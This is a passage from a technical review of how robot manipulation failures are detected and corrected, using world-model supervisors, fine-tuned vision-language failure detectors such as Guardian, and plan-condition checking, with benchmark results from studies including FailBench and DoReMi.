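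World-model risk was high in 34% of episodes, and these included 65% of the failures. But slightly over half of the high-risk episodes succeeded. The table implies that the risk exceeded its threshold in about 24% of all successful episodes, far more than the 5% target, apparently because the episodes did not resemble the calibration set closely enough. CheckVLA can tolerate false alarms better than a robot that stops at every alarm, because it keeps the arm moving and only changes the plan.

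### How much the alarm adds to task success

On the 50 standard test tasks of RoboCasa365, the full system succeeded 36.1% of the time. Replanning at fixed intervals, with almost the same number of policy calls, succeeded 27.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time to explain the difference of 8.5 percentage points. Calling the policy when an alarm went off instead of at fixed intervals added 3.9 points. Adjusting the blend to the size of the risk added another 2.6, and the memory of earlier progress added 2.0.

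So less than half of the gain comes from choosing when to intervene. The fixed schedule is also a strong baseline, since it had already raised success by 4.5 points over running each chunk to its end. Without that baseline, the alarm would have seemed responsible for improvements that come from replanning more often.

CheckVLA also helped when nobody disturbed the robot. On 606 held-out configurations, the success rate was 61.4% without a supervisor, 64.8% with fixed-interval replanning and 68.9% with CheckVLA.

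#### Repairs after the same alarm

To compare repair methods fairly, the team restored the simulator to the moment of the first alarm and tried each method from there. The rescue and harm rates cover a single repair, while the last column gives results when further alarms were allowed later in the episode.

| Repair | Rescue | Harm | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next regular policy call | 7.4% | 4.8% | 34.0% |
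| Generate freely, drop the actions whose time has passed | 10.1% | 8.9% | 39.8% |
| Fix the first actions, ignore the rest of the old plan | 13.2% | 6.8% | 42.4% |
| Real-time chunking, an existing way to join chunks | 13.7% | 4.1% | 45.6% |
| Fixed blend of old and new plan | 12.8% | 3.7% | 46.0% |
| Blend set by a shuffled risk value | 14.4% | 3.6% | 44.3% |
| Blend set by the current risk | 16.9% | 2.8% | 47.6% |

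Generating a chunk freely caused the most harm and the largest jump in movement at the changeover. The best rule had the highest rescue rate and the lowest harm rate. It also beat the version with shuffled risk values, so the size of the alarm is useful for deciding how much to change. A single repair still rescued only about one failure in six.

Delay matters at least as much as the choice of rule. With the best rule, success would be 55.8% if new actions were available immediately, but it falls to 47.6% with a delay of three steps and 31.4% with a delay of ten. Waiting for the next regular policy call gave 34.0%, so rewriting the chunk is worse than leaving it unchanged if the policy needs a full second to respond.

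An audit of 140 remaining failures found that 31% followed a missed or late alarm. In 24%, physical recovery had become impossible before new actions could start. Another 19% involved unclear predictions during contact or when something blocked the view. In 14%, the alarm was correct but the policy produced no adequate action. Better detection would help with some of these cases, but fixing the last group requires a better policy.

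### VLA-Corrector: stopping when the scene drifts

CheckVLA's supervisor learns from successful, failed and deliberately disturbed episodes. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, use only successful demonstrations. Their monitor, a network with about 40 million parameters, takes the current image features and the current action and predicts how the features will change over a short interval. The drift score compares the direction of the predicted change with that of the actual one:

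*E* = 1 − cos(predicted change, actual change)

The score is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Predicting the change instead of the whole scene reduces the influence of everything that stands still.

The alarm threshold is the median of the last 15 scores plus three times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that single outliers barely affect. Once the score has stayed above the threshold, normally for five steps, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and the policy plans again. This rule adapts to each episode without a calibration set, but it has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. It could also miss a slow drift, because gradually rising scores raise the median too.

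Replanning from a bad position can repeat the same mistake, so VLA-Corrector steers the new plan. It calculates which change in the features would offset the drift, and adjusts the actions during generation so that they are predicted to change the features in that direction.

On RoboTwin, with 5,000 episodes per method, VLA-Corrector raised the success rate of π0.5 from 65.4% to 73.1%. Executing 30 actions from each chunk instead of 50, without any monitor, achieved about half of that gain, reaching 69.4% with the same computing time per step as VLA-Corrector.

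A further test on MetaWorld, a simulated suite of 50 tasks, examined failure detection separately from correction. All four methods computed new action chunks while the robot was moving, called the policy a similar number of times and ran for 2,500 episodes.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New chunk at fixed intervals | 61.3% |
| New chunk after an alarm | 62.4% |
| New chunk after an alarm, steered in a random direction | 61.9% |
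| New chunk after an alarm, steered by the monitor | 67.1% |

The timing of the alarm added about one point, which is within the margin of error, and the steering added nearly five. Together with CheckVLA's results, this suggests that the gap between prediction and observation helps more when it is also used to shape the correction than when it is used only to decide when to replan.

Pan and colleagues also tested a real six-joint arm on nine tasks, with 20 trials per task for each method. Mean success rose from 55.6% to 73.3%. The gain was 8 percentage points on ordinary pick-and-place tasks, 17 on precise alignment and 28 on tasks where a person moved the object or the target during the attempt. This pattern fits the method, since a chunk becomes outdated when something moves. But the real-arm tests had no control that replanned at fixed intervals, so some of the gain may come from replanning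 more often. Causes of the remaining failures included targets that had moved out of reach, a gripper that blocked the view and tight insertions that would have needed force sensing.

### Foresight: learning from outcomes alone

Foresight estimates the risk of failure from a world model's predictions, without comparing them to what actually happens. Each time the policy outputs a chunk of actions, the world model uses the last eight frames and the planned actions to predict the features that should follow. A small transformer then computes a risk score from all the predictions so far. Training requires only a success or failure label for each episode, and Foresight does not use the policy's internal state.

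This design can in principle work with any policy, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested it with six: OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0.5, SmolVLA, ACT and GR00T N1.5. The table compares Foresight with the LSTM version of SAFE on three suites of long simulated tasks. Length is the mean number of steps in a successful episode.

| Suite | Length | AUROC, Foresight | AUROC, SAFE | Balanced accuracy, Foresight | Balanced accuracy, SAFE |
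|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Foresight's advantage is clearest on the longest tasks, but it is smaller in AUROC than in balanced accuracy. The balanced accuracy figures are best cases, because the team chose for each method the false-alarm level that maximised them.

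Some of the balanced accuracy may also come from elapsed time. Foresight, when trained on π0-FAST and tested on OpenVLA, had an AUROC of 0.64 but a balanced accuracy of 0.90. With a constant threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would imply an AUROC of at least 0.80, so the difference must come from the threshold varying with time. If successful episodes end early, such a threshold can work partly like the clock described earlier.

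On real robots, Foresight detected failures with an AUROC of 0.93 for ACT, 0.87 for π0.5 and 0.79 for SmolVLA on a small ReactorX arm, and 0.89 for GR00T N1.5 on a Franka arm. It beat the other detectors in three of these four settings. The ReactorX episodes all had nearly the same length, so elapsed time explains little of Foresight's performance on that arm.

Detectors trained on one policy didn't always work on another. A detector trained on π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94 on ACT, but one trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that π0.5 often recovers from a missed grasp while ACT does not, so a detector trained on ACT treats every miss as a failure. Even a supervisor that doesn't read the policy's internal state can depend on how that policy behaves.

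Foresight takes 184 milliseconds per check on a powerful data-centre processor, while SAFE takes less than one millisecond. Foresight runs once per chunk, so a slip during a chunk cannot affect the score until the next check. It also only detects failures and does not correct them.

### Policies that predict their own images

CheckVLA and Foresight add a separate world model. Some newer policies, called world action models, already predict future images as part of choosing their actions, so those predictions can be used to check the actions. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) compares the predicted images with the real ones to decide whether the robot should continue its current chunk of actions or plan again. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) supports this approach, having found that larger early mismatches went with higher failure rates.

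Detecting failures accurately may still raise the success rate only slightly. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) presents FAVOR, a system whose verifier separates failed from successful episodes with an AUROC of 0.992. After an alarm, a VLM compares the predicted image with the current one and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the cup", which the policy tries to follow. Yet success rose by only a quarter of a percentage point on LIBERO, to 98.10%, and by 0.38 points on LIBERO-Plus, to 72.98%.

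A likely reason is that instructions have little effect on the policy. With the same image, its attention patterns were almost identical for the original instruction and an empty one, and the team had to amplify the effect of the text. Some alarms may also have come too late to help.

### Failures that leave no gap

A gap between prediction and observation shows that the world did not respond as predicted. If the robot carries out a bad plan accurately, there may be no gap to detect. *GreenWAM* (2026), which presents another world action model, includes an episode in which the policy put the blocks in the wrong order and correctly predicted that result. A robot that firmly grips the wrong fruit is a similar case. In CheckVLA's four groups, a quarter of all failures had both low policy uncertainty and low world-model risk. Detecting such errors requires a supervisor that compares the scene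 with the instruction.

The lime episode is harder to classify. A world model trained only on successful grasps should predict that the lime rises with the gripper, so the miss would produce a gap. A model also trained on failed grasps might predict the miss. Once a prediction restarts from an image of an empty gripper, an accurate model predicts that the gripper stays empty, and the gap closes. Most of the evidence then comes from the few steps around the miss, which is another reason to keep a history of gaps.

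Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA only in simulation and with a limited set of disturbances. When they left one kind of disturbance out of the supervisor's training, timely recall for that kind fell from 76–80% to about 70%. Small harmless changes, such as camera jitter or a new background, raised the rate of unnecessary interventions from 4.8% to 5.6–7.4%. Larger changes in the cameras, the control timing or the tasks require recalibration and new tests. VLA-Corrector's monitor also helped less when it was trained on a different benchmark. In one comparison on MetaWorld, a monitor trained on MetaWorld demonstrations raised success by 10.0 points, while one trained on LIBERO raised it by 3.1 points.

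## Can a vision-language model be trained to recognise failures?

A VLM can compare the scene with the instruction, as a supervisor needs to do to notice that a robot has firmly gripped the wrong fruit. It needs only the instruction and some images, so a single VLM could in principle supervise many different robots. General-purpose VLMs already have some ability to recognise failures, and several teams have tried to improve it by training VLMs on examples of robot failures.

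### Why failures are scarce

People record demonstrations to show a policy what to do, so few recordings end in failure. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) counted 838 failures among 12,625 usable recordings from RH20T, a collection in which people steer robot arms by hand. Someone has to label the failures collected by running a policy, and sets of failures staged by hand stay small. The public real-robot part of RoboFail, a widely used set, has 30 episodes.

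AHA, a 2024 system by Duan and colleagues, was an early one to produce failures automatically. A program altered successful trajectories in the simulator RLBench, for instance by weakening the grip or turning the gripper to the wrong angle. The team used the resulting examples, about 49,000 in all, to train a VLM to state whether a step had succeeded and, if not, why. All the failures were simulated, and none were planning failures. AHA's larger model reached 64% accuracy on execution failures in RoboFail, while the general-purpose model GPT-4o reached 80% in a later test by Pacaud and colleagues.

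### How Guardian's training examples are made

Pacaud and colleagues built Guardian's training set from successful recordings of 52 RLBench tasks and of real WidowX robots in BridgeData V2, which FPC-VLA also used.

A language model creates some of the planning failures by changing one object, target location or state in a correct plan. Simple rules create the others by swapping steps, deleting them or inserting steps that contradict the rest.

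To create execution failures in simulation, a program picks one step and changes the movement, and the simulator shows the result. The gripper may stay open at the right position, close slightly off target, handle the wrong object, or leave the right object in the wrong place or state.

Nobody can rerun a real recording with a different movement, so the real failure examples rely on two substitutions. In the first, the images stay the same and a language model or a rule rewrites the instruction so that it no longer matches them. In the second, the starting image replaces the final one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. The team considered using image-editing models to show failed movements but judged them physically unreliable. The real failure examples therefore contain no slipping objects or badly aligned grippers, and Guardian has to learn what those look like from simulation.

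The full set has 36,876 examples, about half of them successes. To check that the simulated failures were realistic, the team ran a policy called 3D-LOTUS++ on 92 RLBench tasks and labelled three failed episodes per task by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to that in the training set.

#### Reasoning traces and separate camera views

Each training example also includes a written argument, 118 tokens long on average. A large VLM, InternVL3-38B, writes the argument after receiving the object positions, the robot's state and the true cause of the failure. For an execution example, the argument describes the images before and after the step, then assesses whether the robot completed the step.

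Guardian is InternVL3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, fine-tuned with LoRA. The team compared three ways of using the written arguments. Accuracy is the mean over all test sets.

| Written reasoning | Accuracy, execution | Accuracy, planning | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 s |
| In part of the training, not in use | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 s |
| In training and in use | 0.83 | 0.84 | 4.3 s |

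Most of the benefit for plans comes from training with the arguments, which adds no time once the robot is working. Writing them out during use makes each check about six times slower. A robot can wait 4.3 seconds between two steps of a task, but a supervisor that slow cannot stop a moving arm in time.

Guardian also encodes each image separately, which preserves small details, whereas AHA pastes the views from several cameras into one grid. With several cameras, separate encoding raised accuracy on execution from 0.74 to 0.83. With a single camera, encoding the images from before and after the step separately raised it from 0.69 to 0.72.

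#### Accuracy on each kind of failure

The table shows how often Guardian recognised each kind of failure, measured on four test sets that label the kinds.

| Execution failure | Detected | Planning failure | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 96% | Contradictory steps | 100% |
| Gripper closes off target | 89% | Wrong state or placement | 90% |
| Gripper stays open | 86% | Wrong order | 88% |
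| Wrong object | 85% | Missing step | 86% |
| Wrong state or placement | 61% | Wrong object | 63% |

Overall, Guardian detected 76% of failed steps and 85% of invalid plans. It wrongly flagged 9% of successful steps as failures, so if errors were independent, a task with five successful steps would have about a 38% chance of at least one false alarm.

Among execution failures, Guardian does worst on actions that finish normally but leave the right object in the wrong place or state. To find out why Guardian makes mistakes, an annotator examined its written reasoning in 300 random cases from three real-world test sets. Depending on the set, 68% to 93% of the wrong verdicts began with a wrong description of the images. In the other wrong verdicts, the description was correct but the conclusion did not follow. Improving Guardian's perception would therefore help more than improving its reasoning.

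#### From simulation to real robots

Pacaud and colleagues also trained the same model on each half of the data separately. The table shows accuracy averaged over planning and execution, except for RoboVQA, which has no plans. The last three columns show results on real-world datasets that were not used in training.

| Training data | Simulated test set | BridgeData test set | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
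|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated only | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Real only | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on only one half of the data raised accuracy by 17 points on test data of the same kind, but changed it by anywhere from -9 to +6 points on the three outside test sets. Training on both halves raised accuracy on those sets by 10 to 13 points. The two halves seem to complement each other, which fits how the team made them, with failed movements in the simulated half and images from real cameras and rooms in the real half.

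Guardian's lead over GPT-4o is smaller. On execution failures, Guardian scored 0.86 to GPT-4o's 0.80 on RoboFail and 0.85 to 0.79 on RoboVQA, and the two models tied at 0.77 on UR5-Fail.

### Does Guardian help a robot finish its tasks?

The team attached Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, which writes a plan and carries it out step by step. Guardian checks the plan and every step. When it reports a failure, its reasoning goes back to the system as a hint and the robot may try again, up to three times.

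On ten unseen RLBench tasks with 100 episodes each, Guardian raised mean success to 54%, from 45% with no check. The largest gain was on sliding a block to a target, from 7% to 31%. InternVL3-8B without failure-detection training reached 49% in the same role, so nearly half of the improvement came from adding a VLM check rather than from the training. A version trained without written reasoning reached 51%.

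The real-arm test used three tasks on a UR5: putting food in a box, arranging fruit on plates and stacking cups. In half of the episodes, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working. The table gives total results across the three tasks.

| Supervisor | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, untrained | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
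| Trained without written reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Adding the untrained model as a supervisor rescued many disturbed episodes, in which the robot badly needed a second attempt, but it lowered success when nobody interfered. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. Guardian raised success both with and without disturbances. Its gain under disturbance is far too large to be chance, but its gain in undisturbed episodes is less certain, because with 60 episodes per setting a difference of ten could still be chance (a p-value of about 0.06).

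### Pairing a recording with the wrong instruction

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) built an entire training set by changing only the instructions attached to successful recordings from CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with blocks, a drawer and a light. It paired half of the recordings with an instruction from a different task in the same category, so a recording of a robot lifting the red block might come with the instruction to lift the blue one. The method takes little work and can be applied to any labelled collection of demonstrations. It also makes the model use the instruction to detect failures, since the movement always looks competent.

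I-FailSense builds on PaliGemma2, a VLM with three billion parameters. Three small classifiers attached to different layers vote on the outcome, and the VLM's own answer counts as two more votes. On CALVIN recordings kept out of training, I-FailSense was correct 91% of the time with one camera. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B was correct 68% of the time and GPT-4o 58%.

Grislain and colleagues also report that this training transfers to physical errors such as dropped objects. I-FailSense detected 89% of 400 failures produced by AHA's method, compared with 70% for AHA's larger model. But the test included no successes, so a detector that always reported failure would score 100%.

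Their test on real recordings suggests this is a serious problem. The version trained only in simulation accepted 29% of successful real recordings with one camera and 32% with two, so it reported failure for most recordings whatever the outcome. Retraining the small classifiers on real data raised accuracy to 71% and 74%. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL reached 69% and 75% on the same recordings.

### FailSafe: failures that come with a recovery

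A verdict of failure doesn't tell the arm where to move. *FailSafe* pairs each simulated failure with a movement that repairs it, using three steps:

1. A motion planner guides the arm through a series of poses that completes the task. The program shifts or rotates one pose, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the run only if the task then fails.
2. The program takes a pose from the failed run and matches it with one from the successful run. The difference between them, seven numbers for position, rotation and gripper, is a candidate correction.
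3. The program replays the task, moves the arm to the bad pose, applies the correction and continues. If the task now succeeds, the example enters the training set.

The program looks for a pose on the successful path because reversing the original shift could push the gripper into the object. The replay is valuable because it tests whether the correction works. The labels that *FPC-VLA* derives from successful recordings have no comparable test.

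The procedure produced 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for three tasks with cubes, plus about 56,000 examples without a failure. The team used them to train a seven-billion-parameter VLM. Every ten steps, this supervisor takes over from the base policy, checks for a failure and moves the arm if it finds one. The table gives the number of successes in 75 simulated episodes, 25 for each task.

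| Base policy | Alone | With FailSafe |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 59 | 62 |
| OpenVLA | 11 | 28 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68 | 74 |

The weakest policy gained most, 22.6 percentage points, though it still failed in most episodes. The supervisor worked from a camera angle not used in training. It also helped OpenVLA-OFT with a sphere and a charger, objects missing from its training data, raising mean success from 53.3% to 70.7%. On a different arm, success rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, but the whole gain came from one of three tasks.

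The paper describes the supervisor nudging arms that had become stuck. A random push might also free a stuck arm, but the experiments didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on choosing the right direction. The supervisor's predictions do suggest that direction matters. On 1,712 test examples, its corrections had a mean cosine similarity of 0.65 with the reference corrections (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.01 for GPT-4o.

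In the same test, the trained supervisor distinguished failure from success with 91% accuracy, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-VL output "no failure" every time and scored 24%, which implies that 76% of the examples were failures. A detector that always reported failure would therefore have scored 76%, higher than GPT-4o, so the baseline for these figures should be 76% rather than 50%.

FailSafe added about 4 to 9 seconds to an episode, mostly because the simulator had to plan a new path after each correction. It corrects movement errors but cannot yet correct a wrong choice of object. All of its robot tests were in simulation.

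### Failures from world models

World models can show failed movements in realistic images, which Guardian's real examples lack. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from successful real recordings and changes the actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes. A world model then generates a video of the result. Because the change is known, the program can label each video with the correction. Four automatic checks remove videos with the wrong outcome, visual faults or impossible movements. A VLM trained on more than 120,000 of these failure-correction pairs achieved a 46% recovery rate on a real robot without training on that robot's failures.

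A generated failure may still differ from the ones that robots actually produce. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) therefore reuses the movement from a recorded failure. Its world model shows what would happen if the robot made the same movement in a scene from a successful recording. The method was tested on an industrial task in which a two-armed robot picks up a reel, passes it to its other hand and stacks it. The training data combined 66 real episodes with 75 generated clips. In a separate recording session, a detector trained on both found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real data alone. False alarms fell from 5 to 0 in 41 successful episodes. The result is promising for a factory that wants to monitor one robot, but the test used the same task and robot as the training data.

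### FailBench: the same detectors on other people's robots

Most of the tests so far come from the teams that built the detectors. Navasardyan and colleagues instead compared 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. Each detector received the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, and had to classify it as a success or failure. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The labels came from the original sources, and the team inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand.

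The general-purpose model Gemini 3 Flash detected failures best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model, scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, so newer models may do better.

All five purpose-built failure detectors scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, which has two billion parameters and scored 0.53. The table compares each detector with the model it was fine-tuned from, under the same conditions.

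| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Base model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense (I-FailSense) | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five did worse than their base models, though the difference was negligible for Guardian and FailSense. FailSense performed at chance, which confirms the doubts about its score on the set without successes.

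#### What Guardian's training taught it

Guardian's average combines gains over its base model on some sources with a loss across the rest. Guardian scored 0.85 against the base model's 0.56 on BridgeData V2 examples made in the same way as part of its training data. It also scored 0.74 against 0.58 on UR5-Fail, which Pacaud and colleagues recorded with another robot and kept out of training. The gain on UR5-Fail is therefore real transfer, though to data from the same team. On the other eleven sources in the average, Guardian scored 0.60 and its base model 0.64.

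Guardian beat its base model on four of those eleven sources, most clearly on the real-robot recordings from RoboFAC (0.70 to 0.50). It did worse on the other seven, most clearly on PhAIL, a set of bin-to-bin picking attempts (0.50 to 0.73). Both models received the same input from each source, which was always video. Guardian, however, was fine-tuned to compare images from before and after a single step, and this may have made it worse at using video. The difference in format cannot fully explain the losses, because Guardian did better than the base model on RoboFAC's videos.

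Training can still help, despite the results in *FailBench*. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) reports that its trained model did much better on its data than openly available general-purpose VLMs, which did no better than guessing. Both papers' findings can hold if fine-tuning mainly teaches a detector what failure looks like on particular robots and cameras. Someone who runs one robot in one place may therefore gain a lot from fine-tuning, but anyone who downloads a trained detector for a new robot should first test it against an ordinary VLM.

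#### How a poor detector can publish a good score

RoboFAC-7B's developers report 80.6% accuracy, but it scored 0.53 in FailBench on recordings from its own real-robot source. The explanation is the share of failures. In FailBench's balanced sample, RoboFAC-7B reported failure for all 30 failed attempts and for 28 of the 30 successful ones. The original test set contains 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same error rates, its accuracy there would be

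(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 ≈ 0.81

This matches the published figure. Reporting failure every time would already give 0.80.

### Where judgments go wrong

Detectors do well when they can judge the outcome by which object moved and where it went. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 and Gemma-4-31B 0.95 on RoboFAC's real-robot recordings, which show tabletop tasks with errors people made on purpose. On REASSEMBLE, where people use a robot arm to fit parts onto a task board, the 13 detectors averaged 0.52 and none exceeded 0.60. Success there can depend on whether a peg has gone all the way in, a difference that may affect only a few dozen pixels.

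Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that contact is the main difficulty. Their evidence is strong for assembly but weaker for tasks in general. REASSEMBLE also involves tiny parts and an unfamiliar board, which could also contribute to the difficulty, and the team did not label the failures in all 14 sources by type. They base their broader account on an informal look at a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma-4-31B's. In that sample, the model usually noticed when the robot had handled the wrong object but often missed a slipped grasp, a gripper that had closed on nothing or an object released in the wrong place.

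Guardian's results seem to show the opposite, since it detected 89% of grasps in which the gripper closed in the wrong place but only 61% of wrong placements or states. The difference may come from the examples. When Guardian's simulated gripper misses an object, the object usually stays where it was, so the before and after images look nearly the same. A natural failure can come much closer to success. In both studies, a slightly wrong final position was hard to detect.

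#### A tendency to report success

In the errors the team inspected, Gemma-4-31B often detected something doubtful but still reported success. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later image, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in it. In another, the model relied on one camera view in which grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers, although two other cameras show them still on the table.

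Gemma-4-31B wrote more reasoning when it was wrong, with an average of 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones. Its errors therefore can't be explained by shorter reasoning. The difference doesn't show that reasoning causes errors, because hard cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Guardian's gains from written reasoning came from a different intervention, which was training on arguments written with knowledge of the right answer.

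*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports the same tendency. It calculates that the VLM judge in the simulated suite RoboTwin 2.0 passed 61 of 101 failed runs. It also describes an attempt to correct such a bias by rewriting the VLM's instruction. Like moving an alarm threshold, this reduced missed failures but increased false alarms. On one set of clips, the share of failures that the VLM accepted fell from 26.1% to zero, but it then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

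The tendency is not universal, however. In Grislain and colleagues' tests with one camera, GPT-4o accepted only 25% of the successful simulated recordings and 12% of the successful real ones. RoboFAC-7B reports failure almost every time. A team therefore has to measure the direction of the bias for its own model, prompt and robot.

False reports of success can do more harm than false reports of failure. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) deliberately added errors to the verdicts of a success detector in a system where a VLM gives commands to a robot policy. With 10% errors, performance did not fall. At higher rates, false reports of success severely reduced performance, probably because the VLM moved on to the next command too early, while false reports of failure had a moderate effect. False reports of failure may do more harm in practice, because a real detector may repeat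 the same mistake at every check. The artificial errors were independent, so a later check could correct them.

#### Cropping the image

Cropping the images should help when the detail that decides the outcome occupies only a few pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four images and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the area that would reveal the outcome. They then cropped the images from fixed cameras to that rectangle and ran the detector as before. Mean balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

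The gain was largest, at nearly 11 points, on SIMPLER recordings, which show a wide scene with small objects. Results on three sources got worse, by 2 to 4.5 points. Tests with Gemma-4-31B as the detector suggest that the benefit comes from removing distractions. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image did not help further. On REASSEMBLE, cropping raised Gemini's score only from 0.57 to 0.59, and the best combination with Gemma reached 0.65.

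A majority vote among the three best detectors brought a similarly small gain, from 0.76 to 0.78, and used about three times the computation. It scored only 0.55 on assembly. Force or sound data might help more, and four of the sources recorded one or the other, but FailBench gives the detectors only images and text.

### What FailBench implies for prediction

FailBench tests detectors only on finished attempts, and the detector gives a single verdict on each. It does not test whether a detector can reject a bad plan, name the type of failure or raise an alarm while the arm is still moving. It also does not test whether a VLM can choose between candidate actions, as Li and colleagues asked one to do in their work on Spotter (see "What should the robot do after an alarm?").

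It therefore limits claims about predicting failures only indirectly. A VLM that cannot determine from a complete recording whether a peg is in its hole is unlikely to predict this reliably from the first half. But a supervisor's job is often easier than predicting whether the whole task will succeed. In the lime episode, it only has to detect that the lime is still in the pan while the gripper moves away, and VLMs do best with this kind of visible evidence.

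## How are the steps of a longer plan checked?

Moving a lime to a plate takes one grasp and one release, but most household tasks need many more steps, and each step has to start in the right situation. For example, suppose a robot's plan for boiling water starts with "pick up the pot", but an apple is lying on the pot. The grasp may succeed, and the robot may then carry the apple to the sink along with the pot.

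A supervisor for plans checks two kinds of facts. Preconditions must hold before a step starts, and expected effects should hold when it ends. For boiling water, they might look like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Expected effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the pot | Gripper is empty, nothing lies on the pot | Robot holds the pot |
| Fill the pot at the sink | Robot holds the pot, sink is free | Robot holds a pot of water |
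| Put the pot on the burner | Robot holds the pot, burner is free | Pot stands on the burner |
| Turn on the burner | Pot of water stands on the burner | Burner is on |

The apple violates a precondition of the first step. A good repair adds two steps, picking up the apple and placing it on the counter, and keeps the rest of the plan.

Unlike Fikes's PLANEX1, newer systems check such conditions from images. These systems get the conditions from different sources and check them at different times. A single check of the written plan at the start, like Guardian's, cannot catch later changes, such as a person putting a kettle on the burner while the robot fills the pot.

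### Checks after a step and while it runs

*Inner Monologue* (2022) gave a language-model planner feedback after each step by adding text to its prompt, such as whether the step had succeeded and which objects were in view. In a real kitchen, success rose from 30.8% without feedback to 48.7% with success checks, and to 60.4% when the planner also received scene descriptions.

Feedback at the end of a step can come too late. If a robot drops a box on the way to a table, it finishes the walk before detecting the loss. *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the planner write constraints along with each step. For walking to the table, the constraint is that the robot holds the box. Every 0.2 seconds, a VLM answers a yes-or-no question about each constraint. If an answer is "no", the step ends at once, and the planner makes a new plan with the violation in its prompt.

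Guo and colleagues compared the two schedules on a simulated humanoid robot that had a 4% chance per second of dropping the box it was carrying.

| Checks | Success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | – |
| After each step, by a VLM | 46% | – |
| After each step, with perfect information | 96% | 61.2 s |
| During each step, by a fine-tuned VLM | 96% | 37.3 s |

When the robot carried boxes, checking after each step with perfect information was as successful as checking during it, because the robot could still pick up a dropped box later, but it took 24 seconds longer. When the robot had to avoid obstacles, a check after the step came too late to prevent a collision. With the most obstacles, perfect checks after each step left success at 40%, the same as no checks, while DoReMi, which checks during each step, reached 90%.

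*FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with a newer VLM, GPT-5.4-mini, on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The planner gives each skill a "contract" that lists its preconditions, success condition and failure conditions. About once a second, the VLM receives three camera views from the start of the skill, the same three views from the present, and a summary of changes in position and contact. It outputs "in progress", "success" or "failure". A failure stops the skill, while a success counts only once the skill has ended.

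To test the monitor alone, a person steered the robot through 50 failed and 50 successful executions.

| Type of failure | Failures detected | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Failed grasp | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dropped object | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Collision during approach | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong object | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong placement | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The monitor identified which object was wrong from images, without being given names or positions. These are good results for a general-purpose model, but the scenes contained only one or two boxes. Periasami and colleagues have not yet evaluated the complete system, including recovery, so the effect on task success is unknown.

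### Comparing the scene with earlier ones before a step

A planner that did not anticipate an apple on the pot may not write a condition about it. Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, avoid written preconditions. Before each step, their system compares the scene with stored scenes in which the same step was acceptable:

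1. It turns a colour and depth image into a scene graph. Each object is a node with a state, such as "open" or "empty", and each relation, such as "on top of" or "inside", is an edge.
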